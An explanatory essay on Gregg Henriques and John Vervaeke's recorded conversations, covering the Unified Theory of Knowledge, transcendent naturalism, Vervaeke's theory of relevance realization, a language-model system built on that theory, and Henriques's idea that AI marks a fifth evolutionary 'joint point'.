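# Gregg Henriques and John Vervaeke in conversation on AI, relevance realization and wisdom

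## The two thinkers and their recorded conversations

Gregg Henriques, a psychologist at James Madison University in Virginia, and John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, have recorded several series of conversations about mind, meaning and science. One of them, Transcendent Naturalism, ran for fourteen episodes between July 2023 and June 2024. In these recordings they try to bring human knowledge, from physics to religion, into a single scientific picture of the world, and they discuss artificial intelligence (AI) as something new that they have to fit into this picture. Their ideas also bear on whether a machine could ever have its own goals or become wise, a question Vervaeke has also pursued without Henriques.

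### A divided psychology and a crisis of meaning

Henriques started from a problem in his own field. Psychologists have never agreed on what psychology is the science of, and they use "mind" and "behavior" in several senses. In the second episode of the series, which the transcript site Petersonsphere carries as *Unraveling Emergence*, he partly blames the behaviorists, who studied animals and spoke only of their behavior. Atoms and cells behave too, so the word does not distinguish what psychologists study. The term "minded" behavior would have made that distinction, because it refers to the kind of behavior that only animals show.

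He sees a larger problem behind this, which he calls the Enlightenment Gap. Modern thinkers inherited from Newton a view of the world as matter in motion, which leaves out the knower. From Kant they inherited a theory of how the mind structures its own experience, which leaves unclear how that experience relates to the world. Henriques proposes to close the gap with the Unified Theory of Knowledge (UTOK), a framework for joining the natural sciences, psychology and the humanities. He has taught at James Madison University since 2003, according to the biography in Henriques's *The Design*, and has published three books on his system, in 2011, 2022 and 2024.

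Vervaeke argues that people in modern societies have lost shared ways of finding meaning and becoming wise, and so feel cut off from themselves, one another and the world. He calls this cultural problem the meaning crisis, and links it to rising rates of anxiety, depression and suicide. He made the case in a lecture series of fifty episodes, each about an hour long. A viewer's guide, *[Lecture Club] Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, divides them into twenty-five on the history of philosophy, religion and culture, twenty on the cognitive science of wisdom and meaning, and five on recent philosophy.

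Wayfarer (2023) opened a long thread about the two men, *Vervaeke-Henriques 'Transcendent Naturalism'*, on The Philosophy Forum, an online discussion board. Another member, Tom Storm, disputed the diagnosis, replying that people have probably always had some kind of meaning crisis and that Vervaeke is describing the unease of living among many competing worldviews where there used to be one. Rising suicide rates would not settle the disagreement, since both readings allow for distress and differ over its cause.

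Henriques and Vervaeke have worked together since at least early 2020, when they wrote two essays for *Psychology Today* on a scientific framework for transcendent experiences, listed in the *Curriculum Vitae of John Vervaeke*. In episode 2, Vervaeke explained why each needs the other's work. His own argument that reality has levels is purely structural, so when people ask him what the levels are, he sends them to Henriques's work. Henriques describes the levels, but without the philosophical argument, a critic could dismiss his scheme. Henriques added that Vervaeke's theory of relevance realization, the process by which a mind picks out what matters, had let him develop a far more detailed account of animals and persons than he had before they met.

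They also both prefer to develop theory aloud. In a recording from an earlier series, which Petersonsphere carries as *The Elusive I part 4*, Vervaeke argues that dialogue is more self-correcting and more open to new insight than monologue. But the two agree often and quickly, and some of what they say is improvised. In the third episode of Transcendent Naturalism, which Petersonsphere carries as *Redefining Spirit, Soul, and God*, Henriques warns that he is brainstorming at the very edge of his thinking. Remarks from the recordings therefore deserve less weight than claims from either man's books.

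### The four planes and the joint points

Henriques's central diagram, the Tree of Knowledge, shows the history of the universe as a growth in complexity through four planes of existence: matter, life, mind and culture. An atom belongs to the plane of matter. A bacterium belongs to the plane of life because it carries information in its genes and maintains itself. A lobster belongs to the plane of mind because its nervous system lets it sense its surroundings and move its whole body in response. Henriques dates the arrival of such animals to the Cambrian explosion, a burst of evolution more than 500 million years ago. A judge issuing a ruling belongs to the plane of culture, where people give and ask for reasons in language, an activity Henriques calls justification. Each plane builds on the ones before it, so the judge is also an animal, an organism and a material object.

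A joint point is the transition from one plane to the next. At each one, a new way of processing and sharing information appears, along with a kind of behavior that the plane below does not have. The plane of life begins with genes, mind with nervous systems, and culture with language. Henriques counts the formation of matter from energy at the Big Bang as the first joint point, so these three are the second, third and fourth. He hypothesizes that digital technology, including AI, is now bringing about a fifth.

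A new property alone is not enough for a joint point. Traffic takes many cars and fluidity takes many water molecules, but Henriques counts both as simple effects of aggregation. To separate such cases from the main line of development, he borrows an idea from Tyler Volk, whose book *Quarks to Culture* describes "combogenesis", the joining of things into larger wholes that then become parts of something larger still. Atoms are on this line because they went through this process on the way to human beings, who contain them. Galaxies are also complex, but they are not on it because they contain people rather than being parts of them.

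Within each plane Henriques finds the same progression from parts to wholes to groups:

| Plane | Parts | Whole | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter | particles | atom | molecule |
| Life | genes, organelles | cell | many-celled organism or colony |
| Mind | neural networks | animal with a brain | animal family |
| Culture | symbols and justifications | person | community or nation |

That makes twelve levels. Volk, working separately, also counted twelve, with slight differences. Henriques takes the match as support, but it is fairly weak support because both men were sorting the subject matter of the same established sciences, and the total depends on where one divides the levels.

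Vervaeke pressed Henriques on what changes between matter and life. He said that an atom can exist without the molecule it belongs to, but the parts of a living thing cannot remain the parts they are once they leave it. Henriques agreed and added that matter lacks the self-organizing, self-producing behavior found in life, mind and culture.

### Transcendent naturalism

Henriques and Vervaeke both accept naturalism, the view that there is one world, the natural one, and that the sciences give real knowledge of it. They reject reductionism, the further view that physics, chemistry and biology give a complete account of what exists and that everything else must follow from that account. In his notes to the first episode, Vervaeke (2023) calls the alternative "extended naturalism", the view that reality includes both what the sciences can derive and what they presuppose.

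The argument is that physics exists only because there are physicists, who reason together and take measurements, and because the world has an order that they can understand. Someone who accepts physics but treats reasoning and understanding as illusions undermines the grounds for accepting physics. So a complete account of reality must include the knower as well as the known, or as Henriques puts it, a theory of physics and of physicists.

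A reductionist can grant all of this and reply that physicists are themselves only very complicated physical systems. The dispute is then about how independent the higher levels are. UX Magazine's *understanding consciousness* presents extended naturalism as the view that each layer has causal powers irreducible to the layers beneath it. Vervaeke was more careful in episode 2. He rejected "strong" emergence, in which nothing at a lower level explains the higher one, and held that ordinary, explicable emergence, repeated often enough, adds up to differences in kind. Henriques gave the example of a courtroom, where a judge's reasons have consequences, and he denies that those reasons can be reduced to brain activity. The example makes it plausible that nobody could usefully describe a trial neuron by neuron. A reductionist would still dispute that the reasons cause anything beyond what the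 brains and bodies involved cause, and the example does not settle this.

Both men reject any second, supernatural world above this one. Henriques does not believe in a God who cares about people as a person would, though he thinks the concept of God matters a great deal to how people orient their lives. Vervaeke (2023) contrasts "common" theism, in which God is the greatest of beings, with "classical" theism, in which God is closer to the ground of all reality, and he sympathizes with the classical view. Both still use the word "sacred", which for Vervaeke refers to an encounter with a reality that one can understand more and more but never completely.

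The word "transcendent" adds a claim about knowledge. Vervaeke uses "weak transcendence" for psychological improvement, such as becoming calmer or less selfish. Strong transcendence is the claim that some truths become available to people only after they have undergone a significant transformation. Many parents similarly report that no amount of reading would have taught them what they learned by becoming parents. Vervaeke contrasts this idea with the hope, which he attributes to Descartes and Leibniz, that one fixed method of reasoning could reach every truth, whatever the reasoner's starting point. In the fourth episode, Petersonsphere's *The Power of Ritual in Transcendent Experiences*, he proposes to explain ritual and similar experiences without explaining them away. But transformations can also deceive, so a person who has not undergone one needs some independent way to tell whether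 it revealed a truth or produced a powerful illusion.

The label has puzzled people. In May 2024 tim wood, a member of The Philosophy Forum, wrote that he could "make no sense" of it and asked for an explanation in two or three sentences. His complaint is fair, because "transcendent" usually means beyond nature, which makes the phrase look like a contradiction. Another member, 180 Proof, answered with one very long sentence that a third called "absolutely incomprehensible". Wayfarer had already given the best answer at the top of the thread in 2023, describing an attempt to avoid both scientific reductionism and religious dogmatism by restoring levels of reality to the scientific picture. Combined with Vervaeke's definition, this removes the contradiction, because a person stays within nature but outgrows an earlier way of seeing it, and so gets to know more of it.

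Even some sympathetic listeners remain uneasy. Matt Segall, a philosopher and guest on the series, writes in *Transcendent Naturalism*, on his blog Footnotes2Plato, that he does not feel compelled to identify with naturalism as it is usually defined. One of his readers suspected "Godless physicalism in disguise". The vocabulary is also difficult, and Vervaeke cautioned viewers of episode 2 that he and Henriques were assuming familiarity with a good deal that would be new to them.

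### The recordings

Henriques and Vervaeke made at least three series together before *Transcendent Naturalism*, none of them about AI. In *Untangling the Worldknot of Consciousness*, they used UTOK to sort out the meanings of "mental processes" and Vervaeke's cognitive science to explain consciousness. *The Elusive "I"*, which Pascal and Alderman discuss in *The Liminal Scene*, was a twelve-part inquiry into the self with the writer Christopher Mastropietro. A third series, on psychopathology and well-being, with the doctoral student Garri Hovhannisyan, had reached the eighth of ten planned episodes in 2022.

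Most dates for the later recordings come from Vervaeke's episode pages. The January 2024 and January 2025 dates come from *Dr. John Vervaeke*, LanguaTalk's listing of his podcast.

| Recording | Date | Guests | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcendent Naturalism 1 | 13 July 2023 | none | the case against reductionism |
| Episode 2 | 21 July 2023 | none | UTOK and digital technology |
| Episode 3 | 26 July 2023 | none | the sacred, soul and God |
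| Episode 7 | later in 2023 | Brendan Graham Dempsey, philosopher | meaning |
| Episodes 9 and 10 | later in 2023 | Brett Andersen, evolutionary psychologist | consciousness and mythology |
| Episode 12 | 14 December 2023 | Jordan Hall | the fifth joint point |
| Episode 13 | 10 January 2024 | Matt Segall | spirituality and cognition |
| Episode 14 | 28 June 2024 | Layman Pascal and Bruce Alderman | a look back at the series |
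| Silk Road Seminar | 24 January 2025 | none | a seminar with Henriques |
| UTOKing with Gregg | 8 February 2025 | none | new books, meaning in life, consciousness |

Two terms recur when Henriques and Vervaeke discuss AI. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, answer questions and hold a conversation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match humans across the whole range of intellectual tasks, whereas earlier systems did one kind of thing well.

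Only part of the material deals with AI. In his notes to episode 2, Vervaeke (2023) marks a passage on how digital technologies now interact with their users, and in the recording Henriques applies the idea to chatbots. Vervaeke also mentions that day's news that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google. This dates the conversation to the start of May 2023, more than two months before its release, so the chatbots they discuss are those of that spring. Episode 3 has a single remark on AI, about the need for wisdom before AGI arrives. The conversations with Hall, for which Vervaeke (2023) names the fifth joint point as a topic, go further into AI. According to the time codes that Vervaeke (2024) gives in *Beyond the Binary*, the finale covers AGI, theology, art and literature in a segment of about six minutes. The notes to the February 2025 episode of UTOKing with Gregg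 do not mention AI.

Vervaeke has said much more about AI without Henriques. He had already published a video essay on it when the two recorded episode 2, and he returned to the subject in a lecture, *What AI Can Never Be*, released on 30 May 2025.

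## What relevance realization is, and why they tie it to living things

Any real task involves far more facts and possible actions than anyone could check. With his theory of relevance realization, Vervaeke tries to explain how people and animals manage anyway. In episode 27 of *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, on problem formulation, he shows how large this problem is with a calculation he credits to the psychologist Keith Holyoak. A chess player has about 30 legal moves on each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible sequences of moves. That is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe, and chess is an easy case, with fixed rules and only 64 squares.

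A chess player cannot avoid checking every sequence of moves by glancing at each one and rejecting the bad ones, because that already means checking them all. Players and chess programs instead rely on heuristics, rules of thumb such as controlling the center of the board. A heuristic saves effort by fixing in advance where to look, so it fails when the answer is elsewhere. Vervaeke recalls beating an opponent by keeping their attention on the center while he attacked from the edge.

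### The frame problem

Adding more rules does not help for long. Suppose a programmer gives a cup-fetching robot the rule that it can ignore the color of the walls. The rule fails when a change of color means wet paint. The robot then needs another rule for when the first one applies, and that rule will have exceptions too. Philosophers call this the frame problem. In 1969, the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a narrower version, the problem of stating in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged. In a talk at Leiden, the Vervaeke Foundation's *The Crossroads of Predictive Processing and Relevance Realization*, Vervaeke follows the AI researcher Murray Shanahan in treating the narrow problem as largely solved. The wider problem of how anything finds the relevant facts is still open.

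Vervaeke argues that mental representations cannot solve it either. A cup has countless properties, including its distance from the Moon. To represent it as a cup, a mind must already have selected a few of them, such as its ability to hold water. So this selection has to happen at a level below rules and representations.

This is a good argument against any system that selects only by consulting explicit rules. It doesn't rule out other mechanisms for selecting, and Vervaeke's own theory proposes one.

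### Opposed tendencies in constant adjustment

Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) set out the proposal in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*. They do not define relevance. What matters to a chess player may have nothing in common with what matters to a nurse. According to a listener's notes on episode 30 of the lecture series, Vervaeke concludes that there can be no science of relevance itself, only of how creatures realize it. "Realize" here means both to notice and to make real.

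He models relevance realization on evolution. Biologists have no list of features that make every organism fit, since thick fur helps in the Arctic and harms in a desert. But they can explain how organisms come to fit their surroundings. Offspring vary, many variants die out, and the survivors reproduce. In cognition, the cycle of sensing and moving takes the place of reproduction. A creature's movements change what it senses, which changes how it moves. On each pass, some processes widen the range of things the creature might notice or do, and others narrow that range.

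Vervaeke calls such a pairing opponent processing. His standard example is the autonomic nervous system, in which one branch raises the body's alertness and the other lowers it. No fixed level of alertness would suit both sleeping and meeting a tiger, so the two branches keep correcting each other.

According to episode 31, the most general trade-off is between efficiency, which means getting the most from the least effort, and resilience, which means keeping options in reserve for when conditions change. It includes three more specific trade-offs. A mind can compress, treating a case as one of a familiar type, or particularize, attending to the case's details. It can exploit what is working or explore elsewhere. It can focus on one goal or diversify across several.

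Suppose a woman leaving for work cannot find her keys. She could search every shoe and cereal box in the house, but she starts with the hall table because her keys are usually there, compressing many past mornings into one expectation. When the table is empty, the details of last night become more relevant. She came in by the back door with shopping, so she tries the kitchen. At first it makes sense to keep looking there, but the longer she finds nothing, the more attractive the other rooms become, and she shifts from exploiting to exploring. Then she sees the clock, and a second goal, catching her train, competes with the first. Now she sees the problem differently. She only needs to lock the door, and there is a spare key in a drawer. Vervaeke calls this kind of shift an insight, in which something that seemed relevant stops mattering and something she had ignored becomes important.

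She never applied a rule about how long to search a kitchen, but something determined how many minutes of failure sent her to the next room. Answering "as many as were sensible" brings back the original problem. Vervaeke replies that no formula could fix the balance in advance for every environment, so it has to come from feedback. He points to machine learning, where a network that is too sensitive learns accidental patterns in its data, and one that is not sensitive enough misses real ones. Engineers build powerful networks and then disrupt them, for example by switching parts of them off during training. This shows that opposed pressures can produce good results without anyone specifying the right answer, and that they can do so in a machine, although engineers still choose how much to disrupt by trial and error.

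David Chapman (2026), a writer whose doctoral thesis was on the same problem, said in a recorded conversation with Andrew Conner that Vervaeke's account of how relevance realization works is "probably wrong". His background gives this opinion some weight, but he declined to explain it because he thought the reasons had little bearing on the meaning crisis, the subject of the conversation. He also admitted that he had read only a few of Vervaeke's papers and watched about two of the fifty lectures.

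Chapman's remarks about everyday life suggest a more definite objection. When people make breakfast, he says, the world is obvious, and a salt shaker is for shaking salt. If so, perhaps nobody at breakfast faces a vast space of options, and the explosion exists only in theories that treat thinking as a search. Vervaeke had in effect already replied in episode 27 that obviousness is not a physical or chemical property of a salt shaker, so a scientist has to explain how a brain makes it obvious what to do with one. That is a good reason to want a theory of relevance realization, but it doesn't support this one in particular.

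### Adding prediction

Predictive processing is the theory that brains work by constantly predicting their sensory input and correcting themselves when the predictions are wrong. Some errors are noise, so the brain must estimate how much to trust each one. Researchers call this precision weighting. A driver in fog, for example, relies less on her eyes and more on her memory of the road.

Brett Andersen, later a guest on *Transcendent Naturalism*, had written about how people differ along a spectrum from autism to schizotypy, a proneness to unusual beliefs and experiences. He tells Vervaeke in *Relevance realization, predictive processing, Peterson, and myth* that he noticed all three trade-offs from the 2012 paper in his own work, and realized that each could be read as a difference in precision weighting. For instance, giving errors more weight would make a mind attend to particulars, while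 giving them less would make it rely on general expectations. He emailed Vervaeke, and in 2022 they published a paper with the cognitive scientist Mark Miller. According to the summary in *Exploring the Mind*, the paper treats trade-offs in precision weighting as central to people's ability to ignore things intelligently.

At Leiden, Vervaeke compared prediction to genetics and relevance realization to evolution. Genes are the working parts, and evolution happens when organisms with those parts live in a demanding environment. Similarly, a brain that tries to reduce its errors will run into trade-offs and develop opponent processing to handle them. Prediction and relevance realization also depend on each other, because the further ahead a creature looks, the more possibilities it has to ignore.

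Explaining relevance through precision weighting risks circularity. If a brain gives more weight to the signals that matter for its task, then precision weighting assumes the ability it was meant to explain. Vervaeke told the Leiden audience that his heart sank when the philosopher Andy Clark described precision weighting in terms of task relevance in 2017, and he credits Miller with a more sophisticated account that avoids the problem. But Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the predictive mind*, questions whether relevance simply is precision weighting. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) examines active inference, a version of the theory in which organisms also act to make their predictions come true, and concludes that neither it nor any other framework in cognitive science has solved the problem of relevance.

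### The argument that all relevance is self-relevance

Nothing in the theory so far requires a living body. The argument for requiring one comes in part 4 of *The Elusive "I"*, on Petersonsphere, where Henriques, Vervaeke and Christopher Mastropietro ask whether the self is real or only a social convention, like money. Mastropietro says the second answer is threatening because money loses its value in the desert, away from everyone who accepts it, yet people have gone into the desert to find out who they are.

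Vervaeke looks for something that exists whether or not anyone attributes it, and he chooses agency, since only an agent can attribute anything. His argument then runs as follows:

1. Relevance is not a property of things in themselves. The same fact can matter to Vervaeke, less to Henriques and not at all to a fly.
2. Things are relevant only to a being that has something at stake, and so cares about some information and some outcomes more than others.
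3. Only beings that make and maintain themselves have something at stake.
4. So all relevance is, at bottom, relevance to a self-maintaining being. Vervaeke calls this self-relevance.

For the second step he draws on the neuroscientist Read Montague, who says that people care about the information they process and computers do not. The third step depends on autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces itself. A cell's chemistry, for instance, makes the membrane that holds that chemistry together. Vervaeke says that a fire does not really need wood, because it matters only to us whether the fire stays lit. A paramecium, a single-celled organism that lives in water, needs food for itself and goes looking for it.

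Self-relevance does not require an idea of oneself, which the paramecium lacks. Vervaeke hopes to show in later episodes how relevance to a self, such as concern for one's reputation, grows out of this simpler kind.

Henriques had independently come to see the nervous system in economic terms, as a system for investing effort in which an animal uses pleasure and pain to judge what is worth approaching or avoiding. In his terms, relevance realization tracks the return on that investment. He also persuaded Vervaeke to call the process "recursive", because it has to detect and correct its own mistakes.

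Vervaeke had made the case to Henriques earlier, in The Cognitive Science Show's *Untangling the World Knot of Consciousness Part 8*, by asking what a designer would have to build into a generally intelligent machine. Henriques now treats recursive relevance realization as the basic thing a nervous system does and puts it at the center of his plane of mind. Simple animals have little more than flashes of pleasure and pain. He suggests that animals that moved onto land needed working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once, to compare routes to water. He sees consciousness as relevance realization brought to a focus.

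The paramecium does not fit neatly into this scheme. It has no nervous system, so Henriques would put it on the plane of life, one below mind. In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl, Djedovic and colleagues, including Vervaeke, likewise find relevance realization in all organisms, even bacteria. The two accounts are compatible if nervous systems speed up and centralize something that cells already do, but in that case relevance realization cannot be what separates mind from life.

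### Do only self-maintaining beings have something at stake?

Vervaeke supports this claim more with examples than with argument, and the examples are less clear than they look. A fire also keeps itself going, because its heat dries and lights the next branch. At Leiden he answered that living things, unlike fires, are organized to seek out the conditions that protect and produce them. But a robot vacuum that drives to its charger when its battery runs low also seeks out a condition it depends on. A defender could rightly say that the robot does not make its own parts and that its designers gave it its goal. Still, natural selection gave the paramecium its habit of seeking food, and it is not obvious why a being must produce its parts, rather than just be able to lose them, to have a stake.

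The word "care" also changes meaning during the argument. Montague's contrast between people and computers is persuasive because people feel that things matter. The paramecium example shows only that an organism needs food to survive and behaves accordingly. This is caring in a much weaker sense, and a machine might have something similar without feeling anything.

People also care about things that do nothing for their survival. A hunger striker may die for a cause. Vervaeke himself told the Leiden audience to test whether their lives have meaning by asking, "What do I want to exist even if I don't?" So self-relevance cannot mean usefulness for staying alive. If it means only that whatever matters to someone matters to *them*, it is true of any being that cares about anything and has no special connection with self-maintenance. The most plausible reading is that caring began in organisms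 that had to keep themselves alive, and later widened to include other people and causes. That may well be true, but we can't infer from how caring began on Earth whether it could begin in some other way.

### Relevance to a task

In *Realize What Matters* (September 2026), Theologitis, Light and colleagues turned Vervaeke's theory into design principles for language models. They wanted models to answer questions whose evidence is scattered across more documents than a model can read at once. They took from the theory the ideas that relevance depends on the task and changes as one learns more.

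Their system, R3Con, works in three stages. First, a model reads each document and writes a short note on what it contributes to the task. It then rereads each document and writes a new note, using the notes on all the other documents but not its earlier note on that one, which might mislead it. Next, the model designs a structure that suits the question, such as a table or a graph, and fills it in from the documents. Finally, a program that can write and run code uses the notes and the structure to work out the answer.

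The researchers demonstrate it on Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, a novel told through letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings, by asking whom Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. A newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's wheel, and the captain writes in the ship's log that he plans to tie his hands to the wheel. When R3Con first read the log, it noted that the captain was still alive at the last entry. When it reread the log with its note on the newspaper available, it recorded his death. R3Con found all 13 victims, which none of the nine comparison systems did.

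They also ran two standard tests of reasoning over large collections of documents, using the same underlying model for R3Con and nearly all its rivals:

| System | CorpusQA | Loong |
|---|---|---|
| R3Con | 70.6% | 37.4% |
| R3Con without the structure | 63.2% | 33.0% |
| R3Con without the relevance notes | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| Best of the nine other systems | 50.8% | 29.0% |

Removing the relevance notes hurt performance the most, which suggests that they account for much of the gain. On CorpusQA, R3Con scored 71% and cost $439, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 70% and cost $1,625 running the much larger Claude Sonnet 5.

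The results support the idea that a system judges relevance better when it can revise its judgments given new information. They do not test the mechanism from 2012, since R3Con has no opposed tendencies that keep each other in balance. But they bear on the link with living things, because R3Con had nothing at stake and still picked out what mattered for a question, including a detail whose importance appeared only on a second reading.

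Vervaeke could reply that the stake belongs to the people who asked, just as the fire needs wood only because someone wants it lit. He said at Leiden that language models are "parasitic" on the human ability to find what is relevant. That may explain where the goal came from and how the model learned which details tend to matter, but the program still selected the relevant details in this case. So relevance to a task seems to differ from relevance to oneself, and a system can track what matters for a task without anything mattering to the system itself.

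R3Con did not decide that Dracula's victims were worth counting. In Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, Jaeger, the biologist who led the 2024 paper, treats judging which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. Vervaeke's argument about self-maintenance explains where such judgments come from more convincingly than it explains how anyone finds the facts that bear on a question. A test that supplies the questions cannot settle whether Vervaeke is right about where the judgments come from.

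## AI as a possible new stage in evolution

Henriques is more interested in what happens when billions of people and machines form one network than in whether a single program can care about anything. He thinks the result could be as large a change as the appearance of animals. He calls it the fifth joint point, following the transitions that began matter, life, mind and culture.

### From nerve nets to brains

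Life, mind and culture each began with a new way of processing and sharing information, and Henriques sees the same pattern in digital technology. The computer networks that people built in the twentieth century also process and share information. *Related perspectives*, a page on UTOK's official website, presents these networks as the outline of a new "Digital" dimension.

Henriques explained the idea at more length in a December 2024 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 273*). For most of history, he says, technology stayed fairly separate from human thinking. Writing and money began to feed back into how people process information, and computers did so far more actively. He already held this view in 1997, long before large language models existed.

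He compares the internet to a jellyfish. Before the Cambrian explosion, he says, jellyfish had nerve cells spread through their bodies in a loose net. Evolution then consolidated such nets, producing animals like crabs that could behave in much more sophisticated ways. "We're like jellyfish," he says of the networked world, and he expects language models and closer fusions of human and artificial intelligence to do the consolidating. (Crabs themselves came long after the Cambrian, but other arthropods, the group they belong to, did appear then.)

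Jellyfish already had connected nerve cells. The crab added central coordination, which let the whole animal act in new ways. So more computers and users on the internet would not amount to a fifth joint point unless something coordinated them in a similar way.

However, the comparison gives little reason to expect a good result. A crab's nerve cells live and die together, so natural selection favored nervous systems that served the whole animal. The internet's parts belong to rival companies and governments, and there is only one internet, so selection can't favor better-coordinated ones. A central nervous system also exercises central control, which is one of the outcomes Henriques fears.

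Henriques describes three possible outcomes as attractors, states that a changing system tends to settle into. In the first, digital technology disrupts money, law, borders and shared information until societies collapse into chaos. In the second, governments respond to the disorder with totalitarian control, as in George Orwell's *1984*. He hopes for the "third attractor", a wiser reorganization in which people use the technology for what they value over the long run. He compares humanity to a biplane flying into a hurricane and offers UTOK as a way to read the instruments.

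Rutt told him that this scheme simplifies one of Rutt's own, which has four bad outcomes: neo-feudalism, neo-theocracy, neo-fascism and chaos. He also warned that there are far more bad ways to organize a society than good ones, so people should not choose a new way merely because it is different. Neither man estimates how likely each outcome is, so their lists are useful as warnings but not as forecasts.

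### A new plane or a new tool?

Henriques told Rutt that the new dimension has not stabilized yet. His hypothesis is therefore hard to test, because he can count both disorder and new forms of order as part of the transition. The hypothesis also extends a pattern of only three earlier cases, which he picked out in hindsight.

Social upheaval would not be enough to confirm that AI is a new stage in evolution. The printing press upset churches, states and schools, and it still belongs to culture. According to *Propositional Language as an Ontological Threshold Equal to Life Itself*, an AI-assisted summary of another interview, Henriques sees a deeper difference between AI and writing, because AI computes and generates language itself. The difference is real, since a book cannot answer a question its author never considered. But a chatbot that drafts a contract still serves the human practice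 of making contracts, so it may just be an unusually active tool.

Language models might open a new plane even though they learned everything from human writing. Culture depends on brains, and brains depend on cells, so Henriques would expect a digital plane to depend on culture.

A better test comes from his requirement that a new plane have a kind of behavior that the plane below it lacks. When a hospital uses AI to plan its nurses' shifts, managers can question the plan and reject it, so the program is a tool within the human exchange of reasons. Suppose instead that the scheduling and purchasing systems of a thousand hospitals bargain with one another and settle on practices that no person proposed and that nobody can explain by anyone's purposes. If these practices persisted as staff and owners changed, that would be some evidence of a new plane. Market prices also emerge without anyone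 intending them, but people usually have reasons for the trades that produce them. In the hospital case, nobody would have such reasons even for the individual steps.

Henriques's use of Volk's combogenesis adds the condition that the new whole must contain the old ones as parts. An AI that ran laboratories and factories without people would therefore not be the next step in his sequence, however powerful it became. An organization whose people and AI systems could no longer function apart would fit better. This matches what he says about fusing natural and artificial intelligence.

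The biologist Michael Levin doubts that such thresholds are worth looking for. In Thoughtforms Life's *A discussion between John Vervaeke, Gregg Henriques, Justin McSweeny, and Mike Levin*, Vervaeke repeats his view that differences of degree eventually become differences in kind. Levin answers with the puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. Someone who has to move the sand, he says, only needs to know whether to bring a spoon, a shovel or a bulldozer. Similarly, he would ask of any system whether rewiring it, training it or talking to it works best. Vervaeke mostly agrees, but adds that experiments rest on assumptions that experiments cannot supply.

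Levin's question gives the fifth joint point a practical meaning. If AI is a tool of culture, law, education and argument should keep working on it once people adapt them, but if it is a new plane, they should fail in ways no reform can fix. Laws written for older technology often fail at first, so only a long record of failed reforms would be strong evidence that AI is a new plane.

### Trade, family and sacred language

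Henriques and Vervaeke discussed the fifth joint point at length with the entrepreneur Jordan Hall. No record has turned up of what Henriques and Vervaeke said together about generative AI in 2025 or 2026, including at the Silk Road Seminar of January 2025.

In episode 11 of *Transcendent Naturalism*, released in September 2023, Hall divided language into three kinds. Trade language lets strangers coordinate without shared history. Family language grows out of the bond between mother and infant, and much of its meaning lies in tone and in what people know about each other. Sacred language brings a group into a shared state, much as music does. Hall repeated this outline in the next episode, but the details are less certain because the most detailed account is an AI-assisted summary, *Three Modes of Language Collapsed Into One by Trade Dominance*.

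The phrase "We are here" can belong to any of them. When a courier texts it to a customer, it is trade language and means the van has arrived. Parents say it to reassure a frightened child in a hospital bed, who can already see that they are there. When a crowd sings it at a memorial, nobody learns anything, but the singing brings the crowd together.

Hall thinks trade language took over when rulers combined many kin groups into cities and states, and that people then began to use it where it does not belong. For example, couples need therapists for problems that family language once handled, and believers argue over propositions about God.

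According to the notes by Vervaeke (2023), he hopes large language models can help people get beyond trade language. According to the AI-assisted summary, he expects machines to handle dealings between strangers, not to speak the other two languages. The machines would do this so well that people would no longer have to share one common way of speaking. For example, the courier could talk as she does at home, and a model would turn her words into whatever the customer needs.

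This would work only if people use trade language mainly because they have to. Schools and employers also teach and reward it, and people may keep the habit after the need has gone. Language models can also produce affectionate words, so they might take over some family language. Rutt later pointed out to Henriques that the models make it easy to fill the internet with fake newspapers, which could make it harder for strangers to trust one another. Rutt wants people to have personal AI agents that filter out such material but still show them some good arguments they dislike. Hall did not claim to be rigorous or original and said he wanted to provoke thought.

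Vervaeke responded by raising mutual modeling and the sensitivity of family language. In the conversation with Levin, he uses "mutual modeling" to mean that a creature that models its surroundings must also model itself, so that it does not mistake the effects of its own body for outside events. Something similar happens between people who are close. The parents at the bedside watch how their child takes their words, while the child studies their faces to judge how worried to be. On this reading, family language is a skill that people develop together, and it would not return merely because machines had taken over trade language.

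Later in the episode, Hall described the internet as the culmination of all media, and Vervaeke questioned the usual distinction between a medium and an intelligence. A telephone carries the courier's words without interpreting them, but a language model that rewrites them has to interpret them and may get her meaning wrong. If people used such models to communicate with one another, they would depend on interpretations they might never notice.

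Henriques discussed the promise and risks of the fifth joint point, and then people's need for others to recognize and value them in authentic relationships. This need is a good test of Hall's hope, because a person could have perfect translation and still not be valued by anyone. Near the end he raised the problem of digital identity, and said that solving it would take a "rotation" on people's identities. He may have been alluding to his iQuad Coin, a symbol for each person's unique point of view. Its name refers to the imaginary number *i*, and multiplying a number by *i* rotates it a quarter turn.

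### The quarrel over AI

By episode 12, in December 2023, OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he had returned within days. Hall told the others that the public debate was splitting between accelerationists, who wanted to develop AI faster, and people who feared disaster and wanted to slow it down. He had watched Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who warns of AI's dangers, resort to what he called "grade school insults".

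In the recording from the Vervaeke Foundation, Hall argues that people cannot yet think adequately about AI, so they fall back on positions that suit their values, biases or incentives and then defend them. He suggests that this happens when people approach the fifth joint point without adequate ways of reasoning. But a public quarrel between two well-known men is weak evidence about everyone else who works on AI, because insults attract more attention than patient disagreement.

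Vervaeke looked for the cause in how people picture reality, building on the work of the philosopher James Filler:

1. Sentences such as "the cup is red" join a subject to a predicate, which encourages people to think that reality consists of separate things with properties.
2. If separate things are basic, the relations between them exist only in the mind.
3. The mind then seems to be a different kind of thing from the world, because it contains relations and the world does not.
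4. Each person is then locked inside a separate mind with no real connection to others, so all they can do is fight.

He proposes to reverse the first step and treat relations as basic, with things emerging from them. He finds this view in both Zen Buddhism and Neoplatonism, a school of philosophy that grew out of Plato's work.

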